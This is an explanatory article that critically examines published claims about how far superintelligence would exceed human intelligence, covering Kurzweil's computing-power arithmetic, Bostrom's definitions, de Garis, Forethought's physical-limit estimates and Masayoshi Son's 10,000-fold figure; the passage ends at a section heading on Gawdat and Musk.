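# Published claims about how far superintelligence could surpass human intelligence

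## Definitions of superintelligence and the kinds of scale behind the claims

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), means a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all intellectual domains. Writers usually contrast it with human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is about as capable as a typical person at most intellectual tasks. The idea goes back to the 1960s, and many people have since published claims about how far a superintelligence would surpass the best humans.

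Published claims about the scale of superintelligence are hard to compare because they use different measures. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time he wrote. Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment group SoftBank, told shareholders that superintelligence would exceed human capabilities by a factor of 10,000, according to Reuters' *SoftBank CEO talks up artificial super intelligence ambitions* (2024). The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that such a machine might be smart in the way an average person is smart compared with a beetle or a worm. He also raised the possibility of an AI with an IQ of 6,455, but only to ask what anyone would learn from such a score. Some people expect machines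 to level off at or slightly above the human level. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues consider this unlikely in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report.

These five claims use different kinds of scale. Kurzweil's figure of a billion is based on computing power, with all of humanity as the baseline. Son's 10,000 is a multiple of "capabilities", which have no agreed unit. The beetle is an analogy, 6,455 is a test score, and "slightly above" gives a position but no distance. Averaging them would make no sense, and neither would concluding that Kurzweil's gap is 100,000 times the size of Son's.

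### Good's and Bostrom's definitions

The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The definition uses the cleverest human as the threshold for every intellectual activity but does not specify how far the machine must surpass it. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

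Good's paper gives several figures within a few pages of the definition, but none of them measures how far an ultraintelligent machine would surpass human intelligence. Taking an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, Good suggested that such a machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes". This is a monetary value, and he was unsure whether it would be positive or negative. He also expected computers to pulse about a million times faster than the brain, but he did not infer that they would be a million times as intelligent. Since the brain does so much of its work in parallel, he thought the machine would probably have to do the same. He also guessed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, doubling the cost would probably be enough to produce an ultraintelligent one.

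Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including science, wisdom and social skills. His 2014 book has the version most people now quote, which describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (repeated in Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*). The later version changes the comparison from the best human brains to humans, and "much" to "greatly". Neither version gives a figure, and Bostrom concedes in the book that the notion is quite vague.

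A definition of superintelligence only has to say what qualifies, so it can leave open how far a machine exceeds the threshold. A machine that barely passes it and one that is a trillion times beyond it, if that means anything, are both superintelligences. Anyone who claims that superintelligence *will be* 10,000 times smarter than people therefore goes beyond the definition and needs a separate reason for the claim.

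### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's book distinguishes three ways for an intellect to be "super", and a good deal of confusion about multiples comes from sliding between them.

Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. By "much" he means several orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). His example is a software emulation of a human brain running at 10,000 times the biological rate. It would read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, though not necessarily a better thesis than the person it copied would write.

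Collective superintelligence comes from having many minds. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one in every 10 billion people is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at the same time.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter in kind. Bostrom says its intelligence would exceed ours by at least as much as ours exceeds that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. As an example, he says that people would become superintelligent if they gained a new mental faculty as useful as complex language.

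Speed and headcount are easier to express as multiples than quality is. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a 2014 online reading group on the book *Superintelligence*, compares the three to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better cakes. In its example of finding a fact on the internet, a person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times faster, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit faster than one. It is "not obvious how to multiply qualitative intelligence by a particular factor", according to the notes.

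Even when a claim gives an exact multiple of people, achievement may not grow by the same multiple. In the discussion under the notes, one reader objected to the MegaEarth reasoning that there may now be 1,000 or 10,000 times as many composers as in Mozart's day, with better training, yet there are not 1,000 Mozarts. The reader blamed the way fields recognize and spread good work, while others replied that earlier generations had taken the easy discoveries. On either explanation, a million times as many people would not produce a million times the achievement, though nobody had data to settle which explanation was right.

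A writer who changes "10,000 times faster" to "10,000 times smarter" replaces a measurable claim about time with a claim about quality that needs other support.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

A phrase like "10,000 times" is meaningful only on some kinds of scale. An ordinal scale, such as placings in a race, gives only an order. The runner-up may have lost by a hundredth of a second or by a whole lap, and finishing fourth does not mean being "twice as slow" as the runner who finished second.

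Celsius is an interval scale because its steps are equal, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise as going from 20 to 30. But its zero is only the freezing point of water, so 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees, and 68 is not twice 50.

Weight is measured on a ratio scale, which has equal steps and a true zero, in this case no weight at all. A ten-kilogram sack is twice as heavy as a five-kilogram sack, whether they are weighed in kilograms, pounds or ounces. Only a ratio scale supports "twice as" or "a billion times as", because on other scales the ratio can change with the unit.

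Where does intelligence fall? The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems by intelligence, they would still have to decide how to put numbers on the ranking. His example is the Elo rating used in chess. Behind it lies a model that gives each player a strength *s*, such that the odds of player A beating player B are the ratio of their strengths:

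odds = *s*(A) / *s*(B)

An Elo rating is the logarithm of that strength, scaled and shifted by arbitrary constants. By the usual convention, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A player rated 2,800 has twice the rating of a player rated 1,400, but the odds between them are about 3,160 to one. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would change no prediction about any game, but it would reduce the ratio between these two ratings from 2 to about 1.6. Ord notes that, for the same reason, one can describe the progress of chess programs as linear (in Elo) or exponential (in odds), and it is unclear which description is better.

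In chess, calling one player some number of times better than another is meaningful if the speaker says this refers to the odds of winning. For intelligence in general, there is no agreement even on what to count. Ord cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns. It would then be measured as capability per unit of data, computing power or prior knowledge, so two systems with identical skills could differ greatly in intelligence. The Legg-Hutter score, which Genewein and colleagues use as a loose theoretical anchor, instead averages an agent's success over all computable tasks, giving simpler tasks more weight.

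Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that minds can even be ranked in a single order of intelligence. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and they see no non-arbitrary way to weigh those goals and environments against each other. A system might score 3.56 under one model and very differently under another that is about as plausible. They add that without a single order, nobody can plot intelligence as an exponential curve.

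The argument is strong against systems that are superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, but weaker against superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. A system that beat people in every domain would come out ahead however the domains were weighted, just as a decathlete who wins all ten events wins under any points table. The claim that such a system is more intelligent than people therefore needs no scale, but a claim about how much more intelligent it is does.

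Even without numbers, the claim that a machine would be as far above people as people are above beetles compares the sizes of two gaps. That requires more than a ranking; it requires a scale with something like equal steps. A skeptic who says the machine would be only slightly smarter than the best humans is also judging the size of a gap, and must explain the steps just as much as Bostrom must.

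### What to ask of a claim

Whether a claim describes the gap between human intelligence and superintelligence as vast or small, readers can ask what quantity it compares, where the number comes from, and what would show it wrong.

Even one person's claims can refer to different quantities. Reuters reported that Son's multiplier applied to "human capabilities". Six days later, Daniel (2024), in *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth to create artificial superintelligence*, reported his claim that the machine would be 10,000 times "smarter than a human", which sounds much more like a claim about quality. The year before, Fortune (2023) reported Son's prediction that AI would be 10 times as intelligent by 2030. Kurzweil's claims also vary. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* summarizes his 2005 book as applying the billionfold figure to the computing capacity that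 people produce in a year. In Big Think's video *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, the figure applies to the intelligence of the combined civilization of humans and machines. The publisher of his later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), promises a millionfold gain to readers who connect their brains to AI.

Some writers get their numbers by counting calculations per second, and some by dividing one signal speed by another. Others extend a test scale past its last real score, draw a diagram, or give no source. When a writer states the derivation, readers can recalculate the result with different inputs. For example, Kurzweil estimates that the brain performs 10 quadrillion calculations per second but mentions estimates 100 times lower, which would make his billionfold figure 100 times larger.

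The claims differ most in how clear it is what would confirm them. In 2045, someone could, with effort, add up the world's new computing capacity and compare it with Kurzweil's figure. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years with 2010 technology, and to finish about ten times sooner. That contest is unlikely to be held, but it is clear what would count as winning. It is unclear what would confirm that a machine is "10,000 times smarter than a human", because one that answered every open question in physics would fit that figure as well as it would fit 100 or a billion. "Only slightly smarter" has the same problem unless its author specifies what performance would count as more than slight.

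### The main claims by date

| Who | Year | Wording | Quantity compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man" | All intellectual activities; no amount |
| Bostrom | 1998 | "much smarter than the best human brains" | Ability in nearly every field; no amount |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today" | Computing capacity produced in a year |
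| Kurzweil, on Big Think | Undated | "a billion fold" | Intelligence of humans and machines together |
| Bostrom | 2014 | 10,000 times the speed of a biological brain | Speed of thought |
| Bostrom | 2014 | As a person compared with a beetle or a worm | Size of one gap against another |
| Bostrom | 2014 | An IQ of 6,455 (hypothetical) | Test score |
| Son, in Fortune | 2023 | 10 times as intelligent by 2030 | Intelligence; no unit |
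| Son, in Reuters | 2024 | "by a factor of 10,000" | "Human capabilities"; no unit |
| Son, in Daniel | 2024 | "10,000 times smarter than a human" | Smartness; no unit |
| Publisher of Kurzweil | 2024 | "enhancing our intelligence a millionfold" | Intelligence of people linked to AI |
| Genewein and colleagues | 2026 | Better than tens of thousands of experts over 10 years, in a tenth of the time | Group performance and time taken |
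| Skeptics of a large gap | Various | Levels off at or slightly above the human level | Position relative to people; no amount |

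## Multiples of human intelligence calculated from computing power

Kurzweil's figure of a billion is one of the few large multiples that come with a calculation. He estimated how much new computing capacity the world would build each year by the mid-2040s and divided that by his estimate of the capacity of all human brains combined. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI researcher Hugo de Garis also compared brains with computers by counting operations. In 2025 the research organization Forethought estimated how far computing could grow before reaching physical limits. Readers can check this arithmetic, but what it implies about intelligence is much less clear.

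### Kurzweil's billion

Kurzweil estimated the computing power of one brain from parts of the brain whose work engineers had reproduced in software. Locating sounds as well as a person does takes about 10¹¹ calculations per second (cps). The parts of the auditory cortex involved hold at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, so he put the whole brain at around 10¹⁴ cps. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum needed about 10⁸ cps, which scales up to 10¹⁵ cps for the whole brain. He then used 10¹⁶ cps because he preferred to overestimate the brain's power rather than underestimate it.

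He multiplied this by ten billion people, well above the 6.1 billion alive in 2000, and got 10²⁶ cps for the human race. For the machines, he expected the world to spend a trillion dollars a year on computing by 2030, and he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ cps by the mid-2040s. A trillion dollars is a billion lots of $1,000, so:

new computing capacity per year = 10⁹ × 10²⁶ cps = 10³⁵ cps

new machines ÷ human race = 10³⁵ ÷ 10²⁶ = 10⁹

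That ratio is Kurzweil's billion.

The 10²⁶ appears on both sides of the division and cancels out. Kurzweil chose the moment when $1,000 would buy as much computing as the human race has, so the multiple is $1 trillion in spending divided by $1,000, or one billion. If the world spent $10 trillion that year, the multiple would be ten billion. His actual prediction is the date when computing becomes that cheap.

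The book gives two dates for it. In the chapter with the billionfold figure, it is the mid-2040s. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the book's appendix, Kurzweil fits a curve to the price of twentieth-century computing and gets there around 2049. The curve is:

log₁₀(cps per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11

For 2045, this gives about 2.4 × 10²⁴ calculations per second. A trillion dollars' worth of computing would then have about 24 million times the capacity of the human race. The curve is so steep that a delay of less than four years would divide this multiple by about 40.

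Computing prices have also fallen more slowly than Kurzweil projected in 2005. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, he writes that a dollar now buys about 11,200 times as much computing, after inflation, as it did in 2005. On his 2005 curve, the gain by 2023 should have been about 220,000 times. He now puts the doubling time for computing per dollar at about sixteen months, whereas in 2005 he put it at one year and falling. If the sixteen-month pace continued until 2045, starting from the curve's value for 2005, $1,000 would buy about 5 × 10¹⁹ cps, and a trillion dollars' worth of computing would have roughly 500 times the capacity of all human brains. Kurzweil nonetheless considers the Singularity, his name for the merger of people and AI, to be on schedule for around 2045.

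The multiple depends just as much on the estimate for the brain. Kurzweil thought 10¹⁶ cps would be enough to do what a brain does. Simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take about 10¹⁹ cps, assuming 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each, 100 signals a second per connection, and 1,000 calculations per signal. Using that figure reduces the multiple for 2045 from a billion to a million. Kurzweil replied that such errors hardly matter when growth is exponential, because a brain estimate a thousand times too low would delay the Singularity by only about eight years. That is a reasonable defense of the trend, but the multiple for 2045 would still be a thousand times smaller.

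AI Impacts noticed two other gaps in Kurzweil's argument. He compares one year's production of computers with the whole stock of human brains, although this makes little difference if computers last only a few years. He also gives no good reason for treating a billion as the threshold. By his figures, the computers produced in a single year will already match all human brains in the early 2030s, and he says only that this would not yet expand our intelligence profoundly enough.

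Kurzweil's longer-range extrapolation conflicts with a physical limit given in his own book. He expected machine intelligence to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence by the end of the century, and in a note he projected that $1,000 would buy 10⁶⁰ cps in about 2099. But he also accepted an estimate by Seth Lloyd, a professor at MIT, that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. At that limit, a computer capable of 10⁶⁰ cps would weigh about two million tonnes, and Kurzweil's projection would require it to cost $1,000.

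### A billionfold gain for each person

In an often quoted version of the claim, people multiply their own intelligence by a billion. Kurzweil also predicted this in Time's *10 Questions for Ray Kurzweil*, saying that by the 2040s "we'll be able to multiply human intelligence a billionfold". The calculation in his 2005 book instead compares new machines with all of humanity, and its result doesn't depend on humans becoming smarter.

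The two claims are easy to confuse because both involve the same multiple. Dividing 10³⁵ cps equally among ten billion people gives each person 10²⁵ cps, a billion times Kurzweil's figure for one brain. For anyone to become a billion times as intelligent this way, the computing would have to work as part of that person's own mind. Kurzweil expects people to connect their brains to computers in the cloud, but that is a separate prediction about biology and engineering, which the price of computing does not support.

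His more recent figure for personal gains is smaller. In 2022, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*, he said people would multiply their intelligence "many millions fold" by 2045. On the first page of his 2024 book, Kurzweil promises "millions of times the computational power" that biology gave us, and a few pages later he predicts that people will extend their minds "many millions-fold by 2045". He does not derive the figure in either passage. The curve from 2005 gives 24 million for that year, which would be consistent with his figure. In September 2026 he was still predicting a millionfold increase, according to the Hungarian news report *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* on itmania.hu.

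So the date has stayed at 2045 while the personal multiple has fallen by a factor of up to a thousand.

### Moravec's retina and de Garis's atoms

One of the brain estimates that Kurzweil drew on came from the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*. Moravec started with the retina, which does some processing of its own before it sends signals to the brain. It detects edges and motion at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each such detection. Matching the retina would therefore take 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second):

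1,000,000 points × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10⁹ instructions a second

Hans Moravec estimated that matching the retina's processing would take about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

This gives a conversion rate between brains and computers, but it doesn't put any machine above a human being. The retina was a sensible place to start because researchers understood what it does well enough to program it. They had no such understanding of most of the brain, and Moravec called the extrapolation risky. The result also depends on the method of scaling up. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls an earlier version in which he scaled by the number of neurons instead of by size and got 10 trillion operations a second, a tenth of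 the later figure.

Hugo de Garis gave a far larger multiple in *The Artilect War*, predicting that this century's technologies would allow people to build "artilects", or artificial intellects, with mental capacities "trillions of trillions of times above the human level". He estimates that the human brain has 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ connections each, and that each connection signals at up to 10 bits a second, for a total of 10¹⁶ bits a second. He compares this with a handheld object that stores one bit on each of its 10²⁴ atoms and can switch an atom in a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds). These figures imply 10³⁹ switches a second, but de Garis writes roughly 10⁴⁰, which he divides by 10¹⁶ to get a multiple of a trillion trillion, or 10²⁴.

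He estimates that a machine the size of an asteroid could perform 10⁵² switches a second, which is 10³⁶ times the brain's rate. *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* gives 10⁵⁵ for the asteroid, although the number of atoms and switching time he lists there imply only 10⁵¹. His forecast of godlike machines is the same in both versions despite the thousandfold difference, so it probably does not depend much on the multiple.

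An example in Kurzweil's 2005 book, an ordinary one-kilogram rock, is a good test of de Garis's method. The rock's atoms move, share electrons and change spin, and Kurzweil writes that these changes of state amount to about 10⁴² calculations a second. That is a hundred times the rate of de Garis's handheld artilect and 10²⁶ times his figure for a person. Yet the rock does little useful computation, because nothing organizes this activity.

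De Garis likewise grants that the top supercomputers were already close to the brain's 10¹⁶ bits a second but "far from being intelligent by human standards", and writes that they lacked knowledge of how brain circuits work. His 10²⁴ is therefore a ratio between two pieces of hardware. It would apply to minds only if neuroscience supplied the missing knowledge, and he states this condition himself when he describes what will follow "if the artilect can be made intelligent".

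### Forethought's 33 orders of magnitude

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, written for Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimated that the effective compute available to AI could grow by about 33 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10³³. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Better software would contribute 13 of the 33 orders of magnitude, better chips 6, and making more chips 14. They measured this growth from the AI technology of their own time and the next few years, so 10³³ is not a multiple of the human brain, and they did not present it as one.

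Davidson and colleagues based the software figure on a comparison with human learning. They estimated that a person's lifetime learning takes 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer), and assumed that training GPT-6, an OpenAI model unreleased at the time, would take 10²⁹. If each of the model's operations was as useful as one of the brain's, GPT-6 would need 100,000 times as much computing as a person to learn, so better software could reduce the computing needed by at least 5 orders of magnitude.

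Gains beyond the brain are also possible, because people spend little of their time on focused study, the material could be much better, and evolution had to build brains within biological constraints. Davidson estimated, in work then unpublished, that such factors leave room for another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude. This brings the total to between 9 and 17, with a midpoint of 13. The ends of that range differ by a factor of 100 million, so 13 is a very rough estimate.

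For chips, the estimate depends on the Landauer limit, a law of physics that sets the least energy a computer must use to erase one bit of information:

minimum energy = *k* × *T* × ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. A calculation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one loses at least 8 bits. Davidson and colleagues rounded this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, and got a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Chips at the time performed about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude below the ceiling. Davidson and colleagues cited an estimate from the research group Epoch that current kinds of chip could gain only about 2 of these orders of magnitude.

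The limit applies only when a computer erases information. Reversible computing, which keeps enough information to run every step backward, could in principle avoid it, and de Garis's artilect depends on this. If his handheld device erased 10⁴⁰ bits a second, it would give off at least 3 × 10¹⁹ watts of heat, nearly 200 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. De Garis wrote that such a machine would explode unless it computed reversibly.

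The estimate for making more chips is based on the energy available to run them. AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity, and Davidson and colleagues thought that share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000 times. Together these give a factor of 300,000, which they count as 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing all the energy the Sun gives off would add a factor of a billion, or 9 more orders of magnitude. Without the Sun's full output, the total is 24 orders of magnitude instead of 33. They also rounded down twice, from 6.5 to 6 for chips and from about 5.5 to 5 for energy on Earth. Without the rounding, the total would be 34, a tenfold difference.

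*Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the physics of brains and computers, gives reasons to think the figure for chips is too high. The Landauer minimum holds only for a switch that is wrong half the time or infinitely slow. A reliable switch needs about one electronvolt, more than 50 times the minimum, and the wires that carry signals around a chip lose energy too. On this analysis, the graphics processors of 2021 were only 1 or 2 orders of magnitude from the practical limit, at least for chips that do the same logic at the same speed. The essay also puts the brain close to its energy limit. If so, most of the growth in computing power would have to come from using more energy, because no chip could do vastly more computation than the brain on the same 10 watts.

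Davidson and colleagues call their work "a rough research note" and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions. They also considered only physical constraints, and they expect that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reaches a limit. Still, their estimate makes it hard to argue that computing has little room left to grow. Excluding the Sun's energy, most of the improvement in chips and several orders of magnitude of software improvement would still leave more than a factor of a billion.

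### What more computing buys

None of these calculations includes a rule for how much intelligence a given amount of computing power produces. AI Impacts quotes Kurzweil calling hardware "necessary but not sufficient", and he expected the software to arrive about a decade after affordable hardware. Yet when he converts 10³⁵ cps into intelligence a billion times more powerful, he treats computing power and intelligence as proportional.

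He comes closest to stating such a rule in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. There he assumes that the world's knowledge of how to build computers grows at a rate proportional to computing power. If *W* is that knowledge, *V* is the computing that a given amount of money buys, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are constants:

*V* = *c*₁*W*

d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*

Kurzweil argues that better computers produce more knowledge, which produces better computers, and that both grow exponentially. He therefore expects the 21st century to bring 20,000 years of progress instead of 100, a claim quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). But his evidence is the price of computers, which does not show how much knowledge each calculation yields. If every tenfold increase in computing added just a fixed amount to the rate of discovery, knowledge would grow only slightly faster than linearly.

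Counting hardware doesn't correctly rank existing brains by intelligence. Elephants have about 250 billion neurons and people about 80 billion, according to *Brain Efficiency*. If intelligence were proportional to neuron count, an elephant would be about three times as intelligent as a person. Long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in higher thought, compared with 20 billion in people. Intelligence evidently depends a great deal on how a brain is organized and what it has learned.

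If ability grows with the logarithm of computing power, each tenfold increase in computing power adds an equal step in ability, whatever the starting level. A billion is nine tenfold increases, so Kurzweil's factor of a billion amounts to nine of these steps. The table compares this with two rules under which ability grows faster.

| If computing rises tenfold, ability | Kurzweil's 10⁹ becomes | De Garis's 10²⁴ becomes | Forethought's 10³³ becomes |
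|---|---|---|---|
| Also rises tenfold | 1 billion times | 1 trillion trillion times | 1 billion trillion trillion times |
| Doubles | 512 times | About 17 million times | About 8.6 billion times |
| Rises by one fixed step | 9 steps | 24 steps | 33 steps |

The differences between the claims are much smaller under the logarithmic rule. De Garis's multiple is 10¹⁵ times Kurzweil's, but his 24 steps are less than three times Kurzweil's nine.

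Nine steps also can't be converted into a multiple of human intelligence, because the ratio of two logarithms depends on the unit of computing power. If a brain does 10¹⁶ calculations per second and a machine does 10²⁵, the logarithms are 16 and 25, a ratio of about 1.6. In billions of calculations per second, the logarithms are 7 and 16, a ratio of about 2.3. Only the difference of nine is meaningful, as with temperatures in Celsius. Whether nine steps is a lot depends on how much one step adds, in IQ points or any other measure.

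It is also an assumption that intelligence grows with the logarithm of computing power. Someone who uses it to argue that the gap between superintelligence and human intelligence will be small needs evidence for it, just as Kurzweil needs evidence that intelligence is proportional to computing power.

One reply is that software will improve too. If better software multiplied effective compute by Forethought's figure of 10¹³, it would add 13 tenfold steps to Kurzweil's nine, for a total of 22. That is a much bigger gain, but ability would still rise only one step with each tenfold increase. A stronger reply is that a new method can change how much ability each step adds, or do something the old method could not do with any amount of computing.

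This has happened before, as the computing a dollar could buy grew about 2.8 billion times between 1969 and 2016, by Kurzweil's calculation. In 1964 Kurzweil visited the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, whose Perceptron, a neural network with a single layer, could recognize printed letters but failed when their size or font changed. Rosenblatt thought that stacking many layers would solve the problem, but he had not tried it. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a single-layer Perceptron could not tell whether the lines in a drawing were all connected. Networks with many layers needed more computing and data than anyone could afford until the 2010s, when they began to produce the advances behind today's AI.

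The extra computing in those years made a different method practical, and a logarithmic curve drawn through the Perceptron's scores would have missed that change. This does not mean that computers became 2.8 billion times as intelligent. Another billionfold increase in computing might make another new method practical, but predicting that would require an idea of what the method is, as Rosenblatt had in 1964, and that idea can't be derived from the price of computing.

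## Multiples stated without a calculation

Kurzweil and de Garis showed their arithmetic, so readers can redo it. Masayoshi Son, the former Google executive Mo Gawdat and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, have made similar claims with much less explanation. Son has come closest to explaining his figure of 10,000, which he has linked to the difference in brain cells between a person and a goldfish, but he has also told shareholders that he picked it himself.

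### Son's 10,000

At a phone-industry trade show in Barcelona in February 2017, Son predicted that within 30 years a single chip would have the equivalent of an IQ of 10,000, according to The Japan Times (2017). Fortune (2017), Total Telecom (2017) and Futurism reported the same figure, and the first two added that he compared it with the human average of 100. But *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says* (Pressman, 2017) reported that a computer would have an IQ 1,000 times the average person's, which would be a score of 100,000. Son almost certainly gave a score of 10,000, since four of the five reports agree on it. Even if IQ scores could be divided, a score of 10,000 would be only 100 times the average.

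According to Total Telecom, he predicted in that speech that by 2018 a processor would have more transistors than the brain has neurons, which he put at 30 billion, and 30 times more in 30 years. An IQ of 10,000 doesn't follow from either prediction. A transistor is also just a switch, while a neuron has a thousand or more connections.

In October 2023, Son told SoftBank's annual business conference in Tokyo that AGI would arrive within ten years and be ten times as intelligent as "the sum total of all human intelligence", according to a Reuters story carried by CNN (2023). He also predicted that superintelligence would follow within 20 years and surpass human intelligence by a factor of 10,000, as TechSpot reported in *SoftBank CEO says artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be here*.

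Son used goldfish to explain the 10,000. Kita City's *アントレプレナーの生き方（5）* (2024), a Tokyo school handout about entrepreneurs, quotes him as saying that a goldfish has about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as a person. In 20 years, he said, the gap between AI and people would be as wide as the gap between people and goldfish. In English, the speech is best known for his taunt "Do you want to be a goldfish?", meaning someone who refuses to use AI, which Taylor (2023) reported in *Softbank's CEO says you'll end up like a mindless goldfish*.

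The handout is a secondhand account, but Son made much the same comparison when he met the South Korean president, Lee Jae Myung, in December 2025. He told Lee that the difference between a human brain and a goldfish's "is 10,000 times" and that "we will become fish", according to *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* (2025), an AFP report published by SpaceDaily.

At least some of the time, Son's 10,000 is the ratio of neurons in people to neurons in goldfish. That ratio gives no reason to expect that a machine will be as far above people as people are above goldfish, and Son did not estimate how many artificial neurons such a machine would have. The ratio also leaves out learning, although he had just told the audience in the 2023 speech that intelligence depends on both learning and hardware, meaning the number of neurons. Ranking intelligence by neuron count would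 put elephants well above people.

Masayoshi Son described the number differently, and without mentioning goldfish, at SoftBank's shareholders' meeting in June 2024. According to the transcript, SoftBank Group's *第44回定時株主総会* (2024), he put superintelligence at about 10,000 times as smart as any genius and stressed that he did not mean the work of 10,000 people. He said that he had settled on 10,000 himself and believed he was the only person to give a figure. He added that 100 times would do just as well, because a genius would be no match for either machine, but that he pictured it as 10,000.

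One shareholder asked Son to explain the reasoning behind the figure of 10,000, and suggested that it might depend on the definition, since computers already calculate more than 10,000 times faster than people. The question appears in SoftBank Group's list of submitted questions, a second document from the meeting that is also titled *第44回定時株主総会*. Son did not answer it at the meeting.

Four months later, Son called the figure "my definition of ASI" in an interview with CNN's Richard Quest, according to a translated transcript in Wallstreetcn's *Masayoshi Son* (2024). That makes superintelligence 10,000 times smarter than the human brain by definition. Only the date, 2035, is still a prediction, and nobody can check it without a way to recognize such a machine. In the same interview, Son estimated that building it would take 200 million chips, 400 gigawatts of power and $9 trillion. The factor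 of 10,000 doesn't come from the power estimate either, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts and 400 gigawatts would power 20 billion brains.

Son gave no multiple for superintelligence in his June 2026 statements. He said that AI models would design their successors until the result was "exponentially smarter than all of us", according to Quartz (2026). In *CEO Message*, his annual message to investors, Son (2026) wrote that superintelligence will "far surpass human intelligence", which is close to Good's wording from 1965. He did give multiples for SoftBank's net assets, which are easy to state because amounts in yen have a true zero. He said those assets had grown 15-fold from 1994 to 2010 and 25-fold from 2010 to 2026.

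| Date | Machine | Figure | Compared with | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | A computer chip | IQ of 10,000 | Average IQ of 100 | Within 30 years |
| October 2023 | AGI | 10 times | All human intelligence combined | Within 10 years |
| October 2023 | Superintelligence | 10,000 times | All human intelligence combined | Within 20 years |
| June 2024 | AGI | 1 to 10 times | One person | In 3 to 5 years |
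| June 2024 | Superintelligence | 10,000 times | Any genius | In about 10 years |
| October 2024 | Superintelligence | 10,000 times | The human brain | By 2035 |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence | 10,000 times | "Us" | No date reported |
| June 2026 | Superintelligence | "Far surpass" | Human intelligence | Sooner than he had indicated |

Son's baseline changed far more than his multiple. There are about eight billion people, so if their intelligence could be added up, an AGI ten times as intelligent as all of them would be 80 billion times as intelligent as an average person. By June 2024, Son was describing AGI as at most ten times as intelligent as one person. The claim shrank by a factor of eight billion in under nine months, though he still used the terms "AGI" and "ten times".

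Son's claim about superintelligence shrank in the same way, from 10,000 times the intelligence of all humanity to 10,000 times that of one genius. The goldfish comparison supports only the smaller claim, because it compares one brain with another. The 2024 speech is also inconsistent. Son described superintelligence both as 10,000 times human intelligence and as 10,000 times any genius. He put a genius at ten times an ordinary person, so the second claim is ten times as large as the first.

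Son and Musk both have a commercial interest in AI. SoftBank owns most of the chip designer Arm and has put $64.6 billion into OpenAI for a stake of roughly 13 percent, according to Constantin's *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands* (2026). Musk started an AI company in 2023. These interests don't make their claims false, and Son was already using the multiple of 10,000 before SoftBank began investing in OpenAI in 2024.

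### Gawdat's billion and Musk's "all humans combined"

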